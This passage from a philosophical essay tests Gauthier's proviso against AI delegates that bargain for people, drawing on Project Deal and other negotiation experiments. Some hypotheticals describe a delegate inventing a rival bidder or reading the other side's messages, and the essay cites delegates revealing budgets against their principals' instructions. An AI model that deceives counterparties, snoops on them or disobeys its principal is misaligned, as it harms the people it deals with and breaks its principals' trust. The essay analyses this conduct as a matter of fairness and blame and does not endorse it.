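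B may also object to having strangers read her messages. If Gauthier measures harm by preferences, he can count that objection just as he could count her dislike of being pestered. If she would have paid 8 to prevent the intrusion, a sale at 95 again breaches the proviso, but a sale at 90 does not, because it leaves her 2 ahead. Under the proviso, the delegate can therefore take the information without asking and compensate her with a slightly lower price.

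Gauthier has a more promising argument in the 1979 essay, where he says that coercive authority exists to overcome "force and fraud", which he regards as inefficiencies. Snooping is inefficient too. If A and B must each spend 5 on guarding their secrets, the surplus falls from 40 to 30, and an even split gives each of them 15 instead of 20. Both would gain from a law against snooping. But this law would rest on their agreement, not on the proviso, and A has a selfish reason to accept it only if he is also at risk. If A's delegate can read B's messages but B cannot read A's, A gets 35 without the law and 20 with it.

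In practice it may be hard to say whether a delegate had permission. Zhu and colleagues told the buyers' delegates not to reveal their budgets unless they had to. Many disobeyed when a seller asked, and some then agreed to pay more than the retail price. The proviso can forbid such a price even though the seller only asked a question. If B could have bought the same goods elsewhere at a retail price of 100, paying A 115 leaves her 15 worse off than she would have been without him. The proviso therefore forbids A from charging 115 after asking openly, but it may allow him to charge 95 after reading her messages.

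The stronger models in that test, DeepSeek's two models and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, never paid more than retail, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen models sometimes did. Better models may stop overpaying, but they may also become better at getting other delegates to reveal private information. Anthropic expects that, as agents trade in more competitive markets, people will try to trick them into revealing what they should keep private.

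### Bargaining more skilfully

The last advantage comes from negotiating skill and requires no secret. A's delegate may choose a better opening price, concede more slowly, or notice sooner when B is about to give in.

Anthropic's Project Deal measured what negotiating skill is worth. Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had $100 to spend. Anthropic then ran four copies of the market in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know how the markets differed.

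Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare their prices. A seller with Opus received $2.68 more for the same item than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so either advantage was roughly an eighth of the price. One seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bicycle for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

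The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. These were colleagues who had volunteered to trade small things with one another, and people might examine a deal more closely if they were buying a house.

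Gauthier's argument for fair terms relies on narrowly compliant people to refuse unfair ones, so it weakens if people cannot recognise when terms are unfair. For example, a buyer who sees nothing wrong with a price has no reason to refuse it as unfair.

In this market, having a better model helped a principal, but telling the delegate to bargain hard did not. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, and once Anthropic allowed for this the difference was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave it did not pay less.

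Zhu and colleagues found that weaker negotiators lost more as sellers than as buyers. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong negotiator and GPT-3.5 and two Qwen models as the weak ones, and compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did when it bargained against itself, and weak sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. All nine models in that test are now out of date, and Anthropic has released several models stronger than Opus 4.5, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about delegates on sale today.

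Models have not simply become more alike as they have improved. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Illusion of Rationality* whether stronger reasoning would lead models to settle on one rational way of bargaining. They tested six models available in late 2025. Each played 120 games as a buyer and 120 as a seller, over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller but badly as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles.

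Under the absence test, a principal may keep whatever his delegate wins in this way, as long as the other side still gains from the deal. A buyer who pays $2.45 too much for a useful bicycle is still better off than with no bicycle. Deals that a weak delegate fails to close don't count against anyone, because nobody has a duty to trade.

But under this test, a principal can also breach the proviso because the other side's delegate was incompetent. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. If the second snowboard was worth less to him than its price, he was worse off than if the seller had not existed, and the seller gained from his loss. In that case the seller breached the proviso, although neither the seller nor the seller's delegate need have done anything wrong. The same applies to buyers who dealt with the weakest sellers in the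 experiment by Zhu and colleagues. When the buyer's budget was below cost, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to sell at a loss in almost 18.5 per cent of cases.

### What Gauthier assumed about his bargainers

None of these advantages could arise in the bargain Gauthier imagined. In the 1979 essay, people are "equally rational, and so all must choose the same principle". On pages 60 and 61 of *Morals by Agreement*, he describes an ideal case in which everyone also knows the relevant facts, knows that the others know them, and can follow the others' reasoning.

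Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, treats full information as a separate condition. On his reading of Gauthier, people ought to do what they would agree to do by a rational bargaining procedure, from a rational starting point and "in a situation of perfect information". The proviso helps to settle the starting point but does not give the parties information. In 1979, Gauthier had already distinguished "distributive" justice, which concerns how people share the gains from cooperation, from "acquisitive" justice, which concerns the baseline and includes the proviso.

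Minimax relative concession works only if both parties know the most that B would pay, which sets A's largest possible claim, and the least that A would accept, which sets B's. If each knows only one of the two figures, neither can tell what an equal concession would be. If A's delegate knows both and B has guessed wrongly, it can apply the rule using her wrong guess and still get 95, as it did by keeping quiet. Once both figures are disclosed, negotiating skill makes no difference under the rule, since anyone who can do the arithmetic arrives at 80.

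The proviso mostly does not rule out advantages from better information or a better negotiator, which Gauthier excludes through his assumption about the bargainers. He had a reason to say little about conduct, since he argued in 1979 that a hypothetical agreement can be judged only by its terms and not by how it was bargained. But AI delegates actually bargain, and people often object more to how the bargaining was done than to the price.

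The assumption is hard to turn into a duty to share information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism points out that if the parties need a moral rule before they can agree, it becomes unclear what their agreement contributes. Gauthier therefore cannot say that bargainers must share information because concealing it would be unfair. He cannot derive the duty from their rationality either, because a perfectly rational buyer may not know what a car is worth to its owner, and the owner may be just as rational and prefer not to tell her.

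Gauthier's 1979 essay offers a standard for judging prices. It says that someone profits at another's expense when his gain depends on the other person's accepting a smaller proportion of her possible gain than anyone needs to accept. At a price of 95, B gets an eighth of her possible gain, when she and A could each have had half. By this definition A profits at her expense, whether his delegate lied, listened carefully or read her messages, but by the proviso he does not.

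To apply that standard, someone has to know both limits. Project Deal suggests a way to avoid this requirement. Anthropic learned what a stronger delegate was worth by having different delegates sell the same item. A regulator or marketplace could similarly rerun a bargain with the same model on both sides.

Two equally capable delegates can still miss the fair price by a wide margin when each knows only its own limit. When Ríos and colleagues had models bargain against copies of themselves, the two sides seldom did equally well. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the seller did better when the surplus was below about 50 and the buyer did better when it was larger. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the seller kept the advantage up to about 65. The opening price also predicted the final one closely, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. The seller always spoke first, which may explain part of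 its advantage. Equal ability therefore does not make up for the lack of full information, though this does not refute Gauthier, whose bargainers know both limits.

### Are skill and knowledge legitimate endowments?

A defender of skilful bargaining can appeal to Gauthier's own theory. Gauthier gives each person an exclusive right to their own mental powers, and the 1979 essay takes people's characteristics and circumstances as given. Among the sixteen Crusoes, the clever may live better than the stupid. The defender can argue that if A may farm better than B, he may also bargain better. He may then spend his own money on a good delegate, as he may on a good plough.

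But a Crusoe gets nothing from being a good negotiator. Skill at farming adds to A's baseline because it raises what he would have without B, whereas skill at bargaining raises only what he can get from her. Knowledge of her limit would likewise be worthless if she did not exist. Under Gauthier's theory, A may use these advantages, as he may use any of his powers, but they do not increase his fair share, so the fair price remains 80.

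The defender can reply that a duty to share knowledge would discourage people from acquiring it. Suppose B's field is worth 50 to her as pasture. A pays 10 for a survey and finds gravel, which makes the field worth 150 to him. If he tells her and they split the surplus, he pays 100 for the field and gains 50 before the cost of the survey. If he keeps quiet, he may pay only 55 and gain 95. If only one survey in six finds gravel, A can expect to gain about 8 per survey if he has to tell and about 16 if he may keep quiet. Since each survey costs 10, a duty to tell would remove his financial reason to look for gravel.

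This is a good reason to let A keep quiet about the gravel, and the right to the fruits of one's labour supports it. The reason does not apply to the delegate that works out how much B would pay for a car, because the car is worth 40 more to B than to A whether or not anyone discovers her limit. Knowing her limit could help keep the talks from breaking down, but A and B could do that equally well by telling each other their limits.

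The defender has a better argument if there are other buyers. Suppose the car is worth 94 to D. A fair price between A and D would be 77, but A's delegate is skilful enough to get 90. If B did not exist, A would therefore have 90, so that is his baseline when he bargains with her. The delegate's skill has raised A's baseline after all, even though the sale to D never took place. An even split between 90 and 100 is 95, so the delegate can now charge B 95 and still fully comply with minimax relative concession.

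The absence test sets A's baseline at what A would really have had without B. Gauthier could reply that the baseline should be 77, the price D would pay in a fully informed bargain between equals, which would lower B's price to 88.5. But the proviso gives no reason to use 77, because D would have gained 4 even by paying 90.

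## Holdings obtained by earlier coercion

A skilful delegate can raise its principal's baseline a little by getting good offers from other buyers, but robbery can raise it much more. In the earlier example, A took 20 from B years before the talks, so A began with 50 and B with 10 instead of 30 each, and A's delegate got him 70 of the 100 instead of 50. The delegate bargained honestly, but that does not entitle A to the 20 he took.

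### When the principal robbed the counterparty

A's robbery meets all three conditions for a breach. But Torek notes that the proviso binds only people who expect to cooperate, so A could argue that it did not forbid the robbery if, at the time, A never expected to deal with B.

This defence fails under the requirement on page 201 that Lehning quotes. The words "initially acquired by him" concern how A got the goods, and the requirement applies once A and B become partners, whatever A expected earlier. A and B therefore both start from 30.

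A has a better defence if someone else would have treated B worse in A's absence. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a cruel slave owner in an area with only one other owner, who is crueller and would own his slaves if he did not exist. By the absence test, he has not worsened their situation. Similarly, if a second robber would have taken 25 from B without A there, B is 5 better off because of A, and A may count the whole 20. Hubin and Lambeth regard this as a flaw in the test and assume that someone can fix it, but they do not try to do so themselves.

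### When the victim is somebody else

Suppose A took a boat worth 20 from C and is bargaining with B, whom he has never harmed. On page 201, Gauthier first speaks of taking advantage of "any other persons", then corrects this to "more precisely, of any other co-operator". Under the second wording, A may count the boat among his holdings in the bargain with B if C is not a co-operator.

Whether B loses by this depends on whether the boat adds to the joint product. If it adds 20 to both the joint product and A's baseline, A gets 70 of 120 and B still gets 50. But suppose B already has a boat big enough for two, so C's boat helps A only when he fishes alone. A's baseline rises to 50, the joint product stays at 100, and A gets 60 and B gets 40. B has lost 10 because A robbed C, whom she may never have met. She cannot object under the absence test, because she would have had only 30 without A.

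Two robbers, A and D, could exploit the restriction. A takes 20 from C, and D takes 20 from B. A then bargains with B, and D with C, so each bargains only with someone he has not harmed. A starts from 50 and B from 10, and A gets 70, as if he had robbed B himself.

Much depends on who counts as a co-operator. Gauthier's imagined bargain settles principles for a whole society, so C should count if she belongs to it, even when A is selling something to B. This reading fits his theory better than one that considers only the buyer and seller, but it protects only members. In *Breaking Up*, an essay on secession, Gauthier (1994) sets aside groups outside "the legitimate order", without denying that they have claims. He gives Black people in the United States before the Civil War as a certain example and the first peoples of Canada as a possible one. But if slaves are not co-operators, a planter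 bargaining with a merchant may count everything he forced them to produce among his holdings.

### Heirs and buyers

Suppose A's father took the 20 from B, died, and left it to A. If B had never existed, the father could not have taken the 20, so A is 20 better off because of her. But if A had never existed, his father would still have robbed B and left the goods to someone else. A has not made B worse off, so he has not breached the proviso. The words "acquired by him" support the same conclusion, since A inherited the goods and took advantage of nobody.

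This result is hard to reconcile with Gauthier's reasons for having a proviso. He objected to Buchanan's baseline partly because it would encourage people to prey on others before offering them a treaty. A robber who cares about his children has a similar incentive if they can legitimately keep the loot after he dies. Gauthier also writes, in his summary of the chapter on the proviso, that the starting point "must rule out all taking of advantage", which would include advantage taken by a bargainer's father.

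Unlike the thief, someone who buys stolen goods may gain nothing from the theft. Suppose A had 30 and paid a thief 20 for B's tools, which are worth 20. A still has 30 in all, and the thief has the profit. If we took the tools out of A's baseline, he would start from 10, losing 20 because of a theft he neither committed nor gained from. If he had paid only 12, he would have gained 8, which we could take out of his baseline and still leave him as well off as if there had been no theft.

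Even a buyer who paid the full price gains from the theft when he bargains with B. She has 10 instead of 30, so she needs the deal more, and the rule gives A 60 and B 40. Gauthier's wording covers how A acquired what he has, but not what other people have taken from B. We could correct for this by counting B as having 30 and leaving A's 30 unchanged. Each would then get 50. A would keep the tools he paid for but lose the extra 10 he would have gained from B's poverty.

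The table compares how a single deal turns out under Gauthier's wording and under a rule that removes every effect of the coercion. The joint product is 100 throughout.

| How A got what he has | Baselines as they stand (A, B) | Division from those baselines | Division under Gauthier's wording | Division with every effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took 20 from B | 50, 10 | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
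| Took C's boat | 50, 30 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| Inherited 20 that his father took from B | 50, 10 | 70, 30 | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |
| Paid a thief the full price for B's tools | 30, 10 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |

### Big and Little

These examples assume that everyone knows who owned what before the coercion, but a variation on Gauthier's story of masters and slaves does not. Big and Little are stranded on an island that grows 10 units of fruit. Big, who is stronger and faster, takes all of it. He then beats Little to make him grow a garden, which yields another 5 units for Big. Eventually Big offers to stop the beatings if Little will work willingly.

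Suppose that forcing Little to work takes Big effort worth 4, so Big has 11 and Little has nothing. If they worked together willingly, the garden would yield 9, and they would have 19 to share. Bargaining from 11 and 0, they would divide the surplus of 8 equally, which gives Big 15 and Little 4.

The proviso sets different baselines, 10 for Big and 5 for Little. Big would have eaten all 10 units of fruit if Little had not existed, so the proviso allows him that much. It bars his gain from the garden, because he cannot garden and got the produce by making Little worse off. Little could have grown 5 for himself if Big had taken the fruit and then left him alone. The division from these baselines is 12 for Big and 7 for Little, which Big should accept because he gets only 11 by force.

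Little could make the same argument about the fruit. Without Big, he would have had all of it plus his garden, a total of 15. If Little had been faster, the baselines would have been 0 for Big and 15 for Little, and the division would have been 2 for Big and 17 for Little. The proviso allows either result and anything in between, so it cancels what Big gained from the beatings but lets speed and strength decide who gets the fruit.

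Suppose instead that the island would have grown 20 units of fruit for Big alone, because its plants suffer when two people live there. Big gets only 11 by beating Little, 9 less than he would have had alone. Big is therefore no better off because of Little, so the first condition for a breach is not met. The beatings seem to fall under the exception for people avoiding a loss of their own. The baselines of 11 and 0 stand, so Big gets 15 and Little gets 4.

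Gauthier could reply that the exception covers only losses "through interaction with that person", and that living on the same island is not interaction. But he measures the effects of interaction by imagining the other person absent, and without Little, Big would have 20. Little would have 25 without Big, so he too may take whatever he can. When each loses more from crowding than he could recover by force, the proviso does not forbid either from preying on the other, so they are back at Buchanan's natural distribution.

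Similarly, a shopkeeper might earn 20 without a rival but only 10 with one. If he extorts 5 from her, he has 15, which is still less than he would have in her absence, so he has not breached the proviso. A principal who grew rich by bullying competitors could therefore pass the absence test, as long as they had cost him more than he took.

### Calculating a corrected baseline

To correct a baseline, we have to identify the acts that breached the proviso, estimate what each party would have today without them, and use those estimated holdings as the starting point for dividing the surplus. The estimate is easy for a recent theft but becomes guesswork as the years pass.

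In the absence test, we imagine that a person was absent, but Hubin and Lambeth point out that Gauthier does not make clear for how long. If we imagine that a father had never existed, his daughter would not have existed either, so he could abuse her terribly and still not count as having worsened her situation. If we imagine a person absent only briefly, the test becomes too strict. When two people who have often helped each other compete for some object, the loser might have got it if the winner had been away that day. If the winner is also better off for having won, through pride or reputation, he or she has breached the proviso.

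Whether A may keep goods he stole long ago depends on how much of his past presence we imagine away. Suppose A traded with B for ten years, which left her 25 better off, and then took 20 from her. If A had never existed, B would be 5 poorer than she is, so he may keep everything. If he had been away only on the day of the theft, she would have 20 more, so taking the goods made her worse off. We can't settle the matter by removing just the theft from their history, because calling it a theft assumes that B had a right to the goods, and Gauthier uses the absence test to find out which rights people have.

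Growth is a further complication. Suppose A took 20 from B thirty years ago and left it idle, while B would have invested it. Without the theft, A would have 30 today. B now has 10.

| Yearly return B would have earned | B's corrected baseline | Division of 100 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50, 50 |
| 2 per cent | 46 | 42, 58 |
| 5 per cent | 96 | None possible, because the baselines add up to 126 |

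A small change in the assumed rate of return can therefore determine whether any bargain is possible. If B might have spent the money instead, no record will show how much she would have had.

What A owes also depends on the kind of compensation. In a 1979 review, Gauthier argued that recognising aboriginal rights in Canada would cost the European community fairly little, and far less than indigenous peoples were claiming. In *Aboriginal Rights*, Griffin (1981) replied that Gauthier's arguments work only if different moral principles apply to different peoples. He added in a note that Gauthier's principle guarantees only that people who lose their land end up materially no worse off, although Gauthier writes as if they would be better off.

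Compensation that leaves people no worse off can be much less than the price they would have agreed to freely. Suppose land was worth 20 to the people living on it and 200 to the settlers who took it. Leaving the inhabitants no worse off costs the settlers 20, but inhabitants who were free to refuse might have sold for 110. Treaties cannot always supply an agreed price either. Griffin notes that treaties ceding land covered only about a third of Canada, and he considers their legal status doubtful.

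After a few generations, the people bargaining may owe their existence to the original wrong. Suppose A's grandfather drove B's grandmother off her farm, and she moved to a town where she met her husband. Without the expulsion, B would never have been born, so we cannot ask how B would have fared without it. We could treat the grandmother's claim to the farm as something she owned and left to her descendants, just as A's grandfather left the farm to A. A can hardly accept that inheritance and reject B's. But this solution needs a rule about inheritance that the absence test does not provide.

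Gauthier may think old wrongs count for less. In a note to *Breaking Up*, he qualifies a claim about a territory's inhabitants because they might have "recently and unjustly expelled other persons". The proviso does not justify the word "recently". Evidence of a loss disappears over time, but the loss does not shrink, and it grows if the land would have earned a return.

### A rule for a world without past wrongs

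Hubin and Lambeth suggest that the proviso belongs to an ideal theory, which gives these calculations a clear aim. They describe Gauthier's starting point as the situation that would exist if "those bargaining had never violated each other's rights". Like Gauthier's remark about co-operators, this description covers only what the parties did to each other. It also does not show how to get from the actual world to the ideal one.

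Suppose B, who has 10, takes her 20 back from A by force. She ends with 30, the same as she would have had without A, so she does not breach the proviso. But a lawyer who recovers the goods for a fee does breach it, in the same way as the bounty hunter, and so does anyone else who is paid to help her.

Punishment is just as awkward for the absence test. If B takes 25 from A to make robbery unprofitable, she ends 5 better off than she would have been without him, and he ends 5 worse off than he would have been without her, so by that test she has taken advantage of him. But a robber who risks only having to return what he took has little reason not to try.

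Treating the proviso as ideal theory removes these verdicts, but the proviso then does not settle what B may do to A or who should pay for repair. In the case of B's tools, B and A, the innocent buyer, would each have had 30 without the theft, but now have only 40 between them. If the thief has vanished, they must bear the missing 20 themselves. They can absorb it if they have a profitable project to share. Otherwise one of them must lose, and the ideal world gives no reason to choose one over the other.

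In *Breaking Up*, Gauthier applies the proviso to a real country, considering what would happen if Quebec seceded and the rest of Canada broke up. He holds that Ontario and the western provinces could seek to better their own situation but would have to avoid any redistribution that was costly to the Atlantic provinces. People in actual provinces hold what they do partly because of past wrongs, so a rule for dividing a country also needs to deal with those wrongs.

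### Rights that nobody agreed to

Lehning proposes that the parties agree on their rights before they divide the surplus. This would be useful when some holdings were obtained by coercion, because the parties could first settle how far back to look, what rate of return to assume, and whether heirs and buyers must pay.

But they would need a starting point for those talks as well. A, with 50, could wait longer than B, with 10, so he would hold out for a rule that forgave anything as old as his own theft. Gauthier avoids this regress by insisting that rights come before agreement.

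Lehning describes another part of Gauthier's theory that could help, an "ideal actor" who chooses principles without knowing which member of society she is. Gauthier argues that she would choose the proviso. She might turn out to be C, whose boat A took, or B, whom A's father robbed, so she would have little reason to bar only what A himself took from B. She might also turn out to be an innocent buyer, so she would be unlikely to make buyers bear the whole loss. Gauthier wants the ideal actor and actual bargainers to choose the same principle, but an heir who knows that his fortune is stolen will prefer the narrower principle, which bars only what he himself took from the other party.

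Lehning suggests a starting point for land that does not require finding out who expelled whom. Gauthier concedes on page 278 that if all goods were in fixed supply, each person could take only an equal share. Lehning replies that land generally is in fixed supply, so Gauthier should accept an equal initial division of natural resources, as the philosopher Hillel Steiner does. Under this rule, however, people who had bought their land honestly would also lose part of it, and someone whose tools or savings had been stolen would get no help.

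### A delegate that does not know its principal's history

A delegate may receive only a list of what its principal, A, owns. Under the proviso, the baseline still depends on how A got these goods, whatever the delegate knows. If A robbed B, she probably remembers, and the delegate can find out by asking her. If he robbed C, nobody in the negotiation has a reason to mention it. If his father was the robber, the only evidence may be in papers that A controls. The delegate should therefore ask A where his holdings came from, tell B what it couldn't check, and treat her objections as evidence.

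Suppose the delegate still sees an even chance that A stole 20 of his 50 from B. It could split the difference and bargain from 40 and 20, which gives A 60 and B 40. That result is certain to be wrong by 10, because B should have 50 if A stole the goods and 30 if he did not.

A conditional agreement would be better. A and B could divide the 100 into 70 and 30, with A to pay B 20 if proof of the theft turns up within ten years. An honest principal loses little by agreeing to this, and B has reason to suspect one who refuses. But the agreement does not help B if the evidence has gone for good. In that case, wrongly treating the goods as stolen costs A 20, and wrongly treating them as honestly acquired costs B the same. Since the losses are equal, it makes sense to accept whichever account is more likely, unless one side controls the evidence.

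That exception matters because a principal can keep his delegate ignorant on purpose. If A tells the delegate nothing about his past, it can truthfully say that it knows of no claim on his property. A human lawyer who has worked for A for years may have heard about the robbery, but A can start every negotiation with a new delegate that has no memory of earlier ones. B could read every instruction A's delegate has received and still learn nothing about the robbery.

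B can protect herself by assuming that a principal obtained his holdings by coercion if he could explain where they came from and does not. Honest principals would then have a reason to show their records, and silence would become more suspicious as more of them did. The policy would disadvantage honest people who had lost their records, and people driven from their homes are more likely than most to have lost theirs.

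## Applying the absence test to a machine delegate

Even if A keeps perfect records, we have to decide whose absence to consider before we can apply the absence test. When A bargained for himself, he was the only candidate. Now there are three: A, who owns the car; his delegate, which negotiates the price; and the company that built the delegate.

### Whose absence counts

Suppose again that A's car is worth 60 to him and 100 to B, and that A's delegate gets 95 for it by inventing a rival bidder. A negotiates badly and would have sold the car for 75 on his own. If the company that supplies his delegate did not exist, he would have hired another company's delegate, which would have got 92.

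| Who is absent | What would have happened | B's gain in that case | Effect on B, who actually gained 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B finds no car for sale | 0 | 5 better off |
| A's delegate | A sells the car himself for 75 | 25 | 20 worse off |
| The company | A's other delegate sells the car for 92 | 8 | 3 worse off |

If we apply the test by removing the delegate and letting A bargain for itself, the lie counts as harming B, but so does honest bargaining. A delegate that got the fair price of 80 would leave B 5 worse off than A's own poor bargaining would have. Any delegate that negotiated better than its principal would count as harming the other side.

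Removing the company can change more than the price. If B's own delegate came from the same company and found the car for her, she might have had no car without the company. In that case, her loss of 3 disappears.

A breach also requires a gain, and the delegate keeps none of the money. A company that charges a flat monthly subscription, as Meta does for Muse, earns the same whether or not B exists, so by the absence test it has not taken advantage of her, even if it trained the delegate to lie. If the company took a commission on each sale, it could be in breach.

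Gauthier's theory best supports applying the test by removing A, the person the delegate bargains for. His bargainers are people with holdings, the baseline is defined for those people, and a delegate is more like a tool A owns than a third party. But if the delegate is removed along with A, the comparison cannot isolate the delegate's effect on the price.

People do not seem to assign blame by the absence test. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated how likely an outcome would have been without the AI system, the human involved or the developer. The average ratings were about 21 without the AI, 58 without the human and 28 without the developer, so participants thought the AI's absence would have made the most difference. They still rated the developer as the main cause and the most to blame.

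*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that the companies and people behind an agent may point to its autonomy to escape liability, and that operators could then benefit from failing to control it. It suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. Liability under those criteria would extend to the company that charges a subscription, but the criteria do not determine whether B was harmed.

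### How long an absence

Like the abusive father whom Hubin and Lambeth describe, a company benefits if we imagine that it never existed, because its past services to B then count in its favour. Suppose its assistant saved B 300 on her bills last year. Without the company, she would have gained 3 more on the car but missed the 300 saving, so the company has left her 297 better off. On this test, a company's delegates may take more from someone the more useful the company has been to her.

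The test can be too strict if we imagine the company absent only for the moment, because a company that sells delegates may profit from the reputation it gains by beating a rival. If its delegate outbids another for the last ticket to a concert and the company wins customers by advertising the victory, this version of the test counts that as a breach of the proviso, even though the company competed honestly.

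With a delegate, a momentary absence can also make the test too lenient. If A's delegate had been offline for an hour, A would have waited, and B would have heard the same lie that evening.

It seems best to imagine the party absent from the whole dealing, from the first message until B buys a car or gives up looking. Past favours then no longer count, and a short outage does not excuse the lie. But somebody else may take the absent party's place.

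### The two slaveholders

In Hubin and Lambeth's example of two slaveholders, the less cruel one passes the absence test because his slaves would otherwise belong to the crueller one. Gauthier meant the proviso to rule out parasites, but Hubin and Lambeth conclude that it permits a parasite who protects his hosts from worse parasites.

Suppose a slave would have 30 if she were free, has 10 under the less cruel of two neighbouring owners, and would have 5 under the other. By the absence test, the less cruel owner has made her 5 better off. The crueller owner breaches the proviso, but the test counts a loss of only 5 for each of his slaves, because without him they would have belonged to his neighbour. Slavery has left each of them 25 worse off. If the two men were equally cruel, neither would breach the proviso.

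### Copies and rivals

Delegates make it easier to excuse a harm by claiming that somebody else would have done it. Suppose A's delegate persuades B to pay 20 for a worthless warranty. D's delegate runs on the same model with the same instructions, and it was about to make B the same offer. Without A, B would have lost the 20 to D, so by the absence test A has not made her worse off. A human fraudster who makes this claim is usually guessing, but A can run another copy of the model and show that it would have made the offer.

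The excuse works only if there is a second principal. If A had two delegates selling warranties, removing A would remove both, so A could not use one to excuse the other. If the test removed only one delegate, A could create the excuse by keeping a spare copy ready.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents, treats the same problem as a form of laundering. It measures the effect of any agent or group X by

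v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm if X does nothing)

where P is a probability and every agent outside X remains free to step in. When agents can replace one another, v is close to zero for each of them, so each looks blameless. An adversary could arrange this deliberately by spreading one act across several agents.

### Repairing the test

One way to fix the test is to remove all the similar agents at once. With both slaveholders gone, the slaves would have 30, so the two men have made them worse off. HANSARD compares the harm investigators could avert by stopping the whole group with what they could avert by stopping one agent at a time. A large difference indicates that if any one agent had been stopped, the others would still have caused much of the same harm.

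This works for the warranty but not for the car. Suppose C is the only other seller with a suitable car, and C's delegate uses the same model and would have told B the same lie.

| What we imagine | B's loss from the warranty | B's loss from the car sale |
|---|---|---|
| A is absent | None, because D sells her one | None, because C also charges 95 |
| Every seller using that model is absent | 20 | None, because she has no car |
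| A is present but honest | 20 | 15 |

To remove the whole group, we also have to decide who belongs to it. If we include only delegates built on one model, we leave out a rival company's delegate that behaves identically. If we include everyone who would have sold B the warranty, we need to know what people would have done in situations that never arose.

One way to divide the blame is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the difference an agent makes when it joins each possible group of the others. For the warranty, A makes a difference of 20 if D is absent and none if D is present, so A's share of the loss is 10. D's share is also 10, although D sold B nothing. With twenty interchangeable sellers, A's share falls to 1, and he could pay it and keep 19. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that the calculation takes 2^(n−1) comparisons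 for each of n agents, which is more than half a million per agent when n is 20, so researchers usually estimate the value from samples.

Removing one agent and letting the others reorganise works well in some auctions. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two items and three bidders. The first bidder values one item at 6, the second values the other at 5, and the third values the pair at 9. The first two win. If the first were absent, the third would take both items and the others would have 9 between them instead of 5, so the first pays the difference of 4. Counting what the third bidder would have done makes sense here because she would have done nothing wrong. We could let other people step into A's place only in legitimate ways, but we would need to know which ways are legitimate before applying the test.

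Another repair is to ignore what other wrongdoers would have done and compare A's conduct with not exploiting B at all. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Alice steals Bob's golf clubs when another thief would otherwise have taken them, and the paper compares this with a default in which Alice does not rob him. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. They change the act in question while holding fixed some facts about what actually happened. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill the refugees, the refugees would have lived without the bomb. Likewise, if we hold fixed that D did not sell B a warranty, A caused her loss of 20.

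Beckers and colleagues count an act as harmful if it causes someone to fall below a default level of utility. They accept that people will disagree about the default and see this as a strength, because it shows where the disagreement lies. In one of their examples, a patient dies after an AI system misses a tumour that a human doctor would probably have found. The family compares the outcome with a human diagnosis, while the hospital compares it with what could have happened under a policy of using the system, which is more accurate overall. B and the company could disagree about A's delegate in the same way.

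In the car example, the lie harms B if the default is the gain of 20 from an honest sale, but not if it is the gain of 0 from no sale. Gauthier can't simply choose 20, because that assumes B already has a right to an honest bargain.

Comparing A's options with one another doesn't remove the need to choose a default, because such comparisons can be circular. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show this with three tuberculosis treatments, where the second is less harmful than the first, the third less harmful than the second, and the first less harmful than the third. Counting how many people lose has the same defect. Suppose three buyers would gain 20, 10 and 0 under one sales script, 0, 20 and 10 under a second, and 10, 0 and 20 under a third. Two of the three prefer the second script to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third.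 Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking options by expected utility, which cannot produce a circle. But that ranking does not distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit her, and the proviso depends on that distinction.

### Small losses across many deals

A delegate can take a very small amount from each of a great many people. Suppose a retailer's delegate slightly overstates what a product can do, leaving each of a million customers 0.05 worse off than if the retailer did not exist. The retailer gains 50,000 and has breached the proviso a million times. It can't offset these losses against other customers' gains, because the test applies to each person separately. But nobody will spend an hour recovering 0.05, and a customer who keeps only fair agreements would lose more by checking this one than by accepting it.

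Sometimes delegates together cause a loss that no single delegate causes. Suppose 150 delegates each ask B's garage for a quote, intending only to use it as leverage with other garages, and each principal gains 1. B can answer 100 requests in her spare time, but if she gets more she has to pay an assistant 40. If any one delegate had been absent, she would still have had 149 requests and hired the assistant. By the absence test, none of the principals has made her worse off, though together they have cost her 40.

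Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that handles this better. B would have avoided the cost if she had received 50 fewer requests, but not if she had received 49 fewer. Any 50 of the 150 requests therefore count together as a cause, and every request belongs to at least one such group. The Shapley value divides the 40 equally among the principals, and each could pay their share of about 0.27 and still be better off.

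B can hardly collect 0.27 from each of 150 strangers. But if one company runs all the delegates, it can see the requests, limit them, and pay her the whole 40, so it is the natural party to charge under the approach in *Governing AI Agents*. The company may still pass the absence test, because B could have gained more than 40 from customers its delegates sent her.

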